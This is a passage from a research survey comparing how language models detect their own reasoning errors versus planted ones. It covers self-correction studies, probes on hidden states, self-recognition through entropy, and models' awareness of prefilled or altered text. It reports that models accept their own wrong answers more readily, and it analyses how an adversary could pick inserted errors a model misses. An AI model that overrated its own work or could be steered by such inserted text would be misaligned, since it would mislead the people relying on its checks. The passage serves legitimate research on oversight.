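| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.4% of 172 | no errors available | 5.3% of 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% of 274 | 4.3% of 138 | 10.8% of 130 |

With a new label on their own errors, the three models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. With planted errors in the user's turn, Llama 3.1 8B had solved 65.2% of the GSM8K problems and Qwen2.5-7B 89.5%. Harder questions account for some of the difference. Without the two most difficult parts of ProcessBench, the models corrected between 10.5% and 12.5% of their own errors, which is still a small minority.

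Tsui calls these figures a lower bound. A model that corrects its own error when the error appears in the user's turn must have had the knowledge to catch it, but a model that fails again may either lack that knowledge or have it and not use it. The share of errors the model could have caught is therefore at least as high as the share it corrected, and possibly much higher.

This reasoning gives a lower bound on the models' knowledge, but not on the label's effect. All of these errors come from failed attempts, and a model that fails a problem once will sometimes solve it on another try. Some of the corrections may therefore have happened even if the error had not been moved to the user's turn. To measure the label's effect, Tsui would need to give the models a second attempt with the error still in their own turn. Without that comparison, the label's effect on the models' own errors could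 be smaller than 4.3%, or even zero.

Better evidence for a label effect on a model's own errors comes from *Self-Attribution Bias*, which varied the label and the origin separately. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's tests showed which patches worked. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. When the model rated its own patch in a user's message in a new context, AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failing patches.

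These errors are the model's own, and moving them into its own turn made it worse at spotting them, as the label view predicts. But when another model had written the patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the rating model's own turn. The label mattered much less when the model hadn't written the code, perhaps because models can recognise their own output. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model that it had written a patch hardly changed its rating.

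This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding of a large gap for errors that other models produced. The request for a rating may explain the difference. A model asked to rate code is already checking it, so the label has less effect on whether it checks, whereas a model continuing its own turn hasn't been asked to check anything. If so, the planted errors show how the label affects whether a model starts to check, and the patches show a further bias in the check itself that depends on who wrote the code.

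Some evidence also suggests that models find their own errors harder to catch even when nothing labels the errors as theirs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions, all presented in the same format regardless of which model wrote them. It defined the gain from judging as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged those of unrelated models.

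Lu and colleagues also found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or from models in its own family. This could be partly because a strong model gets only the harder problems wrong. Another reason self-checking adds little for the strongest models, they suggest, is that these models already check while they solve, so the errors that remain are ones the first check missed. Qwen3 models, for instance, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

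*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, controls for some of these differences. It looks only at wrong answers and adjusts for how lenient each judge is, how convincing each model's errors are in general, and which set of questions they come from. Every judge was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The paper lists shared blind spots and answer style among the possible causes. If a model checks an answer with the same misconception that produced it, presenting the answer as someone else's won't help.

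## The case that a model's own errors are a different problem

The case for treating a model's own errors as a different problem starts with studies that asked models to correct their own mistakes, with mostly disappointing results.

### The record of self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined intrinsic self-correction and tested it on four chat models. Each model solved a problem, reviewed its solution, and answered again in the light of the review. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K:

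| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With reviews stopped once the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The last column follows the method of some earlier, more optimistic studies, which used the known answers to decide when to stop reviewing. Under that rule, a review can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Without that rule, all four models ended with lower scores than they started with. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single review.

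Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. But a fall in accuracy combines two failures, leaving wrong answers uncorrected and changing right answers to wrong ones, and the second matters more for a strong model. GPT-4 initially got about 191 of 200 problems right. Even if it had then fixed all nine wrong answers, changing ten right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its score. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When simply asked to verify whether its answer was correct, GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.0%, only one problem worse than before. These results are therefore better evidence of false alarms than of an inability to catch errors.

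One of the successful corrections shows how a model's own error can differ from a planted slip. A party needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. With 16 guests invited and bags at $2 each, the cost is $24. GPT-3.5 first removed the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. Its arithmetic was right, so redoing the sums would not have exposed the mistake. GPT-3.5 found it on review only by reading the question differently.

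*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct their own responses in general tasks through prompting alone. Some positive results depended on known answers, as Huang and colleagues had also pointed out. Others began with a poor first attempt. Self-Refine, for example, used badly matched examples in the prompts for the first attempt and suitable ones in the prompts for the correction, so part of the improvement came from better instructions. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test has to start from the best answer the model can give.

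They also found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples. Prompting was enough for a few tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. On other tasks, the difficulty was producing reliable feedback, since models could usually improve an answer once they had it.

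Newer models can gain from reviewing their own work, but not consistently. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether 13 models could tell when errors in a simulator undermine a recommendation based on it, then had them review their judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

### Finding an error and fixing it

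Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't find the error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured finding and fixing errors separately. They collected 2,186 traces of Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn doing five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Most of the traces ended in a wrong answer. For four of the tasks, human annotators marked the first mistake, and they agreed almost perfectly despite having no special expertise.

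The best model, GPT-4, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of the traces. PaLM 2, which had written the traces, reached at most 24.7%. GPT-3.5 hadn't written them and reached only 14.8%, so PaLM 2's low score doesn't by itself show a particular weakness with its own errors. Tyen and colleagues had also chosen the traces partly by whether PaLM 2's answer was right, which they expected to bias its score. They left the comparison between checking one's own work and checking another model's to later research.

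Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first mistake to test whether it could fix the error. They deleted that step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it finish. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they restarted from a random location. They conclude that finding mistakes is the main obstacle.

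Their procedure makes errors easier to fix than usual, though, because the wrong step is no longer there to mislead the model. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* points out that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities needed to solve the original problem. Even with this help, PaLM 2 got most of the problems wrong. It often repeated the deleted step word for word, so the system had to allow up to eight attempts to get a different one.

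Other evidence suggests that fixing an error can be hard even when a model has some sense that it made one. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models answered multiple-choice questions and then reconsidered. They changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some sense of which answers were wrong, but their accuracy barely changed. When a program with access to the correct answers guided the revision, Mistral-Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected about 17% of their wrong answers and Claude 3.5 corrected 37%. Choosing at random among the remaining options would have corrected 33%. A model that does worse than chance probably hasn't made a random slip, and may keep returning to a particular wrong idea. Recognition also varied by task. When the models rated film reviews, they changed wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

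*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports a similar separation in 267 problems about cause and effect. How hard an error was to detect had little to do with how hard it was to correct. All six models missed the error in one problem about survivorship bias, but feedback led to a correction every time. In a problem about selection bias, five of the six missed the error, and feedback led to a correction only 20% of the time.

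### Locating errors in structured traces

A model may also find its mistakes more easily if its working is divided into clear steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* prompted eight open models to write one observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph. When a model's final answer was wrong, a program told it so, and the model identified the first faulty step. The system then deleted everything from that step onwards and let the model try again, up to ten times. Across six sets of problems, accuracy rose by between 15 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

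Some of that rise comes from stopping as soon as one of several attempts succeeds, which also rewards lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. But the restart point still mattered, because the model reached the right answer 2.7 times as often when the text it kept contained no error.

In one problem, Qwen 2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. Its third step used the wrong projection, but it marked the fourth as the error. When it restarted from there, the faulty third step was still in place and led to another wrong answer. It then marked the third step as the error, switched to a different formula and got the right answer, 7.

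With structured working, the text kept after a model diagnosed its own error was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The range was 17% to 67% when the same working was joined into continuous text and the model had to quote the faulty passage. Much of that difference comes from the format, because the system couldn't use 26.9% of the diagnoses that relied on quotations, compared with 0.8% of those that gave a step number. Where both kinds of diagnosis were usable, models with at least 14 billion parameters chose a point after the first error 25% of the time with structured working and 30% of the time with continuous text. Three Claude models judged where the first error was, and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

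The models did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong. On their first check, Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 15% of its wrong answers and GPT-OSS 120B flagged 88%. Both accepted more than 90% of their right answers, so GPT-OSS 120B's higher rate doesn't just come from flagging answers more readily. Across the models, repeated checks fixed 10.8% of initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of initially right ones.

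Even with the best version of the method, which passed the model's criticisms on to its next attempt, six of the eight models gained less than four points, while GPT-OSS 120B gained 22. But GPT-OSS 120B's first attempts may have been well below its best, because the researchers left its separate reasoning section empty to keep all of its working visible. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it rose from 28% to 83%, but it also reached 78% with Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole solution. By the standard of Kamoi and colleagues, much of this gain may come from the restriction on its first attempts, and only the rest from an ability to find its own errors.

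### Stronger models and deeper errors

If models' own errors are the ones they are least equipped to catch, becoming more accurate needn't make a model better at correcting what remains. Li reports that it can even do the reverse. Besides the two weaker models whose recognition and repair rates differed so much, Li tested the more accurate DeepSeek-Chat on the same 500 word problems. Apart from the number of wrong solutions, the figures are percentages:

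| Model | First answers correct | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected on one review | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 60.8 |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, had a lower correction rate than the other two, which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". After a single review, DeepSeek had corrected five of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate (6% to 35%) overlaps those of both other models. The difference after three rounds is more convincing, because DeepSeek's interval (8% to 39%) is well below GPT-3.5's (60% to 75%) and Claude's (53% to 69%).

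To explain the pattern, Li proposes the error depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Li classed 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, which a second look can catch. For DeepSeek the figure was 22%, and most of the rest came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it.

This evidence is weak because each model classified its own errors, possibly incorrectly. DeepSeek's percentages also can't cover all 30 of its errors, since no whole number out of 30 rounds to the 44% given for misreadings. The three models didn't fail on the same problems either. DeepSeek presumably failed on the harder ones, so its low correction rate may be due more to the problems' difficulty than to the kind of mistake it made.

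Li also had each model point to its faulty step before trying to correct it. The correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude. DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight, although Li writes that this step hurt all the models. In the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, PaLM 2 had benefited from being told where the error really was, so the most likely reason for the two declines is that GPT-3.5 and Claude often pointed to the wrong step.

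### How selection makes a model's own errors harder

The low correction rates and the apparent paradox could arise without any special weakness in self-checking. The following calculation, which isn't from any of these studies, illustrates this with invented numbers.

For each step of a piece of working, let $e$ be the probability that the model gets the step wrong and $m$ the probability that it misses an error there. Suppose $m$ doesn't depend on who made the error, as must be true of any given wrong line in the model's own turn.

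An experimenter who injects errors at random steps will find that the model misses a share equal to the average of $m$, written $E[m]$. The model's own errors are not spread evenly, because a step with twice the value of $e$ produces twice as many of them. To get the share of its own errors that the model misses, each step therefore has to count in proportion to $e$:

$$\frac{E[em]}{E[e]} = E[m] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,m)}{E[e]}$$

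The equation follows from the definition of covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(e,m) = E[em] - E[e]E[m]$. The covariance is positive if the model tends to miss errors on the same steps it tends to get wrong. In that case, it misses a larger share of its own errors than of randomly injected ones.

Suppose most steps are easy and a few are hard:

| | Share of steps | Chance of an error, $e$ | Chance of missing one, $m$ |
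|---|---|---|---|
| Easy steps | 90% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hard steps | 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

For randomly injected errors, the share missed is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.125$$

For the model's own errors, it is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.03245}{0.049} \approx 0.66$$

The model misses an eighth of the injected errors and about two-thirds of its own. Hard steps make up a tenth of the working but contain 82% of the model's errors.

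There is good reason to expect a positive covariance, because often the only way to check a step is to redo it, and a model that got the step wrong the first time is likely to get it wrong again. For example, PaLM 2 often repeats a mistake after it has been deleted. The worse-than-chance revisions in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* fit the same explanation.

Some natural errors are also hard to find for reasons unrelated to who made them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble locating the first error in students' solutions, even with a correct solution for comparison.

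### What a gap between the scores can prove

The example supports part of the case for two problems. A model's own errors can be far harder for it to catch than planted ones, and a good score on random injections may be weak evidence that it can catch its own. Selection could therefore explain why the three small models in Tsui's check corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors even after relabelling.

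But the example also has only one checker, with one value of $m$ for each step, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove that they measure different skills. In one case, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained on planted errors recognized 94% of those errors but only 8% of natural ones. Even that drop could in principle arise because the model faced different errors.

Li's paradox can arise in the same way. Suppose the model becomes ten times more reliable on easy steps, so that $e$ on those steps falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and nothing else changes. It now makes fewer errors overall, but misses 78% of them instead of 66%. The miss rate rises because the model makes fewer of the errors it used to catch, so hard ones make up a larger share of the total, even though its checking is no worse.

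Training can also improve a single checker only on easy steps, where the model seldom goes wrong, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a separate skill at catching planted errors. If training eliminated all misses on easy steps, it would cut the miss rate for random injections by more than a third, from 12.5% to 8%, but the miss rate for the model's own errors only from 66% to 65%.

Adjusting for how hard an error is in general doesn't fully solve this problem, because models find different things hard. *Verification Mirage* found that judges were lenient towards their own wrong answers even after such an adjustment. This could mean that models favour their own work, or that each model's answers are wrong where that model is weak, as the formula predicts when $e$ and $m$ differ between models. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare own and injected errors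 that are equally hard for the model doing the checking.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

Selection affects deliberate corruption too, although the adversary selects directly for errors that the model misses. If the chance of an error being used is proportional to $m$, the share missed becomes

$$\frac{E[m^2]}{E[m]} = E[m] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{E[m]}$$

With the same invented numbers, that is 53%. An adversary who used only the hard steps would get 80% of errors past the model. The model would miss only 12.5% of random injections, so testing with them would overstate both its resistance to such an adversary and its ability to catch its own errors.

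In this example, the same hard steps account for both weaknesses, so checking those steps better would help with both. In other cases the weaknesses come from different steps, because a model's own errors come from steps with a high $e$, while an adversary needs only a high $m$. For example, a convincing but false theorem that the model would never write has a high $m$ and an $e$ close to zero. Learning to reject it would make the model safer against corruption without removing any of the mistakes it makes when working alone.

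## Whether models register errors internally and recognise their own text

A model's own errors tend to fall on the steps it finds hard, so scores alone can't show whether it uses one mechanism or two to catch its own errors and resist injected ones. Studies of models' internals offer another kind of evidence. If the two abilities share a mechanism, the same internal signal should appear after both kinds of error. Any difference in how models handle their own text and inserted text should also be visible internally.

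### Predicting wrong answers from hidden states

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The activations for a token after a given layer form its hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers written as $h$. A linear probe is a formula that turns this list into a probability:

$$p(\text{error} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

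Researchers collect traces, mark each one right or wrong, and choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two groups. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on new traces, the hidden states contain information related to correctness, though the model may not use it.

The usual metric is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong trace gets a higher error score than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

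Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to distinguish right from wrong traces, using the hidden state at the last token of models' own traces for 100 competition problems. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence and 0.82 for agreement among five attempts. Stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Results for other models varied. In cross-validation on the 100 training problems, AUROC was 0.67 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.76 for a 14-billion one and 0.98 for a 72-billion one.

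Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors while expressing confidence in them. However, a probe can predict wrong answers without responding to any particular mistake. If the hidden states reflect how hard a problem is, the probe can separate many wrong traces from right ones by difficulty alone.

One of their results raises this possibility. The hidden state after the first step of reasoning predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. They describe this signal as present before any error appears in the text, which would make it a forecast, since there is no error yet to detect. On the 89 problems in that comparison, the full trace did only slightly better, at 0.80.

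To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. The 3-billion-parameter model produced both right and wrong traces for 18 problems. Its wrong traces had an average error score of 0.48 and its right ones 0.28, so part of the signal reflects the individual trace rather than only the problem's difficulty. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.45.

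The trace-specific part seems small. When the probe chose among 12 attempts by the 3-billion-parameter model at the same problem, its choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. If the probe had separated right from wrong attempts at one problem as well as it separates traces across problems, it would have come much closer to 88%.

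*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It measured how much hidden states add to a baseline that already uses information from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a knowledge base, the gains were below 0.005. For Qwen, the identifier alone was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98 on this task, so a high score there needn't reflect any awareness of error.

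### Capability gaps, near misses and fatal steps

Wrong traces also differ in whether the model could still have reached the right answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied this in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning models, using the models' own errors on hard mathematics problems. They cut each wrong trace off at many points and had the model continue several times from each. The share of continuations that ended correctly estimates $V_t$, the chance of success after step $t$. They then took the best chance available at that step or any later one:

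$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \geq t} V_{t'}$$

If $V_t^*$ is at or below 0.1 before the model writes anything, the failure is a capability gap. If it stays above 0.1 to the end, the failure is a near miss, which another attempt might well fix. In the remaining cases, it falls to 0.1 or below partway through, at a fatal step, such as a sign error that makes the rest of an otherwise sound solution wrong. Capability gaps made up more than half of the wrong traces in both models.

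For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, reached 0.77. The difference of 0.04 was below the 0.05 margin that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance.

At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe classified 81% of the traces with a fatal step as correct, about the same share of the capability gaps, and 47% of the near misses. A probe trained with a different design on the same hidden states gave fatal-step traces higher error scores than near misses. The failures a model appears to register therefore depend partly on how researchers train the probe.

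The probes were also poor at finding the fatal step. In ten runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find it never beat a rule that always picked a step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that their labels are too noisy, since each comes from only a few continuations.

Many injection experiments plant an error in a problem that the model reliably solves. This may create something like a fatal step or a near miss, but it can't create a capability gap, which is the most common type of natural failure on problems as hard as these. Fatal steps are the closest natural equivalent of a damaging planted error, and the probe missed most of them.

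### Whether the signal leads to correction

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of using their signal to improve answers. They subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states while the model worked, which raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by at most 3 points and lowered it by 6 at the strongest setting. Asking the model to revise every answer reduced accuracy from 60% to 57%. When they used the known answers to choose which attempts to revise, accuracy rose only to 61%.

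They also took hidden states from a correct trace and put them into a new attempt at the same problem. Accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two sets of hidden states reduced it to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal an error but can't be used to correct it.

The failed revisions fit the evidence from *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that detecting an error often isn't enough to correct it. The transplants are weaker evidence about causation, because hidden states from a different text could disrupt the output regardless of the signal's role. In the same tests, subtracting the error direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Those percentages fit a test of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers, but it is hard to reconcile with a firm claim that the signal can't affect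 reasoning.

Results are more encouraging for simple arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied models' own errors in adding three-digit numbers. Their probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct one from the hidden states, even when the model's answer was wrong. Error detectors based on this finding were over 90% accurate. Probes trained on plain sums also worked on the steps of word problems that involved only addition. When the model redid the steps these probes flagged, its accuracy improved and few correct answers became wrong.

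*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) offers similar evidence. It transferred the hidden states of single tokens from models' reasoning traces on grade-school problems and found that the traces often held enough information to solve the problem even when the model's answer was wrong. In the pencil problem, a model might have 408 available internally while writing 398. Redoing the sum could then recover the right answer, but if the model lacks the capability to solve the problem, there may be no right answer to recover.

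### Consistency heads

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how models check for injected errors. The researchers gave four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers, together with solutions. Some solutions contained a planted error, such as 5 + 8 = 16, and the models had to say whether each solution was valid. The researchers then traced which internal components affected the models' verdicts.

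The most important components were attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier tokens while processing a later one. Bertolazzi and colleagues call some of them consistency heads because they respond to whether the digits of the sum match the digits of the final answer. A solution that says "5 + 8 = 16" and then gives Jane 13 apples fails this check, but one that gives her 16 apples passes, even though the sum is wrong.

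Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly judged both the faulty and the sound version of a solution about 60% of the time when only the sum was wrong, but only 12% of the time when the same wrong number appeared in both the sum and the final answer. Yet all four models tested could do all the sums. The middle layers carried out the check before the correct result became readable in the higher layers. Copying a hidden state from layer 22 back to layer 1 made that result available for the check and raised accuracy by about 81 percentage points.

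Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test models on their own errors, but a check of this kind would probably work better on planted ones. After writing 398 in the pencil problem, a model will usually carry that number through to its answer, so its solution contains no mismatch. If an experimenter instead changes one number in a finished solution, the later lines conflict with it. A model could therefore score well on such edits by comparing numbers, even if it can't redo the calculation. Planted errors are no longer easier to catch this way if the experimenter carries the wrong number through the rest of the solution or cuts the text off immediately after it. Larger models may also do more than compare digits.

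### Confidence after an answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* found an internal signal that affects error detection, although its main experiment used trivia questions with no reasoning trace. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 questions, then judged whether each answer was correct when it was shown again under the words "Your answer". It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

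The researchers trained a probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the model has processed the request to verify. The probe predicted which wrong answers the model would go on to reject, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer. The probe was much less successful at predicting whether a revised answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61.

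To test whether the signal matters, the researchers replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages, which hid the answer from the model. The model could then barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with $d'$ falling from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the hidden state at the line break brought $d'$ back to 0.89. Removing that hidden state from an otherwise normal prompt had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

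This is consistent with the failure of Yuan and colleagues' interventions, because a signal can influence a model's verdict when someone asks for one without enabling the model to work out a better answer.

### No direct test across the two kinds of error

The most direct way to test whether the two skills share a mechanism would be to train a probe on a model's own reasoning errors and try it on injected ones, or the reverse. No published study appears to have done this.

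The nearest equivalent is a further experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. GPT-4o supplied three wrong answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions, and Gemma judged them as well as its own:

| Answer shown to Gemma | Wrong answers accepted (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59 | 1.78 |
| A plausible wrong answer from GPT-4o | 31 | 2.57 |
| A related but clearly wrong answer | 11 | 3.07 |
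| An unrelated answer | 2 | 5.08 |

A probe trained on Gemma's own answers predicted Gemma's verdicts on the clearly wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, and whether Gemma would then give the right answer with an AUROC of 0.82. This is some evidence for a shared signal.

But the probe was predicting Gemma's verdicts and corrections, not whether an answer was wrong. The supplied answers were also labelled "The candidate's answer", so the label changed along with the origin. Gemma knew the answer to most of the questions, but its own errors came only from questions it had got wrong. That difference in knowledge could explain why it accepted so many more of its own errors.

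Phan and colleagues used injected errors to train probes to distinguish correct answers that followed a corrupted trace from correct answers that followed a sound one. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 on two sets of mathematics problems, but a score that high could mean that they simply respond to the corrupted text. The researchers reply that the model's internal states differ between answers that recover and answers that don't, even when both follow corrupted traces. They didn't report how the probes behave on traces in which the model made its own errors, so their evidence of transfer is the small benefit from steering on ordinary problems.

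A cross-test would have to keep the task the same. In the trivia study, the probe for Gemma's verdicts scored only 0.59 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, although a probe trained on that task scored 0.93 on trivia. If a probe trained on errors planted in sums failed on a model's own algebra mistakes, the change of subject might be the cause.

### How models react to their own text

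Even if one error signal serves both cases, a model may respond to inserted text in ways that it doesn't respond to its own. G. and Lindsey measured this with entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)$$

Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. G. and Lindsey report that chat-trained models had three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. When five large models processed one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the difference was not just due to some models writing more predictably. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

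They then followed OLMo-3 32B through its training. After pretraining, its entropy was about the same on its own text as on other models' text. After fine-tuning on example responses, its entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text in the assistant's turn, but higher in the user's turn or with no chat format. After further training on which of two responses people prefer, its entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. The dependence on turn after fine-tuning recalls the conversational-role direction that Tsui found, but no one has compared the two in the same model.

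G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise, which is high when a token was unlikely given the preceding text:

$$S(x_t) = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Models tend to be less certain about what comes next after a more surprising token. They represent surprise in their activations, and steering them towards the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy of their predictions.

The model can react the same way to words it wrote itself. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B a question about haggis, and its answer began "Haggis is". They then asked it to think of a food and started its reply with those same words. Its entropy was higher than when the words followed the haggis question. The reaction depended on whether the words fitted what the model was about to write.

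### Reporting a prefill

Llama was also the model that could sometimes report that the opening of its answer had been prefilled. To find out how, G. and Lindsey replaced its stored activations for the user's question with those from another question. When they prefilled an opening about haggis and swapped in activations from a question about haggis, the opening matched the stored topic and Llama stopped reporting a prefill. They could also make Llama deny writing an answer it had freely written, by swapping in activations from a question that didn't match the answer.

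The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. Llama therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to report the result. Changing the part of the activations that represents surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict, while changing the rest had the full effect. The drop in confidence after unfamiliar text and the explicit report of a prefill thus depend on different mechanisms.

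*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.1. When researchers put an out-of-place word in the model's reply, it normally denied having meant to write it. But if they also added a representation of that word to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to write it. Adding the representation only after the word didn't have a similar effect.

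In both experiments, the model appears to compare the text with what it had planned to write. Such a comparison would do little to catch a mistake that was part of the plan. If the model misreads the pencil problem and plans to add the 58 pencils, a line that adds them will match the plan.

### Detecting altered text and resisting it

A model that recognises that it didn't write a passage won't necessarily reject its content. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings of the question. They then inserted an argument for one of the two options into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn.

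A model counted as detecting the insertion if it said afterwards that some of the text was not its own, and as resisting it if its final position conflicted with the inserted text. The correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08 across eight models, the three placements and both directions of argument.

When its reasoning was altered to argue against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted in 49% of cases and detected the alteration in about 35%. It never denied writing text that was unaltered. It often detected an alteration without resisting it, or resisted without detecting it. When the inserted text was at the start of the reply, these happened in 28% and 12% of trials, respectively. When the text was in an earlier turn, they happened in 4% and 28%.

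An unfamiliar style mainly increased detection, while a conflict with the model's preference mainly increased resistance. Pooling text that argued for and against the preference may have lowered the correlation, since resistance depended heavily on which side the text argued. A preference has no right answer, so the experiment can't show how well a model would resist a false step. It does show that a model can return to its own position without identifying the text as someone else's, and that the reverse can also happen.

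### Surprise as a possible cue

Together, these findings suggest that injected errors may carry a cue of surprise that a model's own errors mostly lack. If models rely on that cue, they could recover from injected errors without being good at catching their own. None of the studies tests this hypothesis directly.

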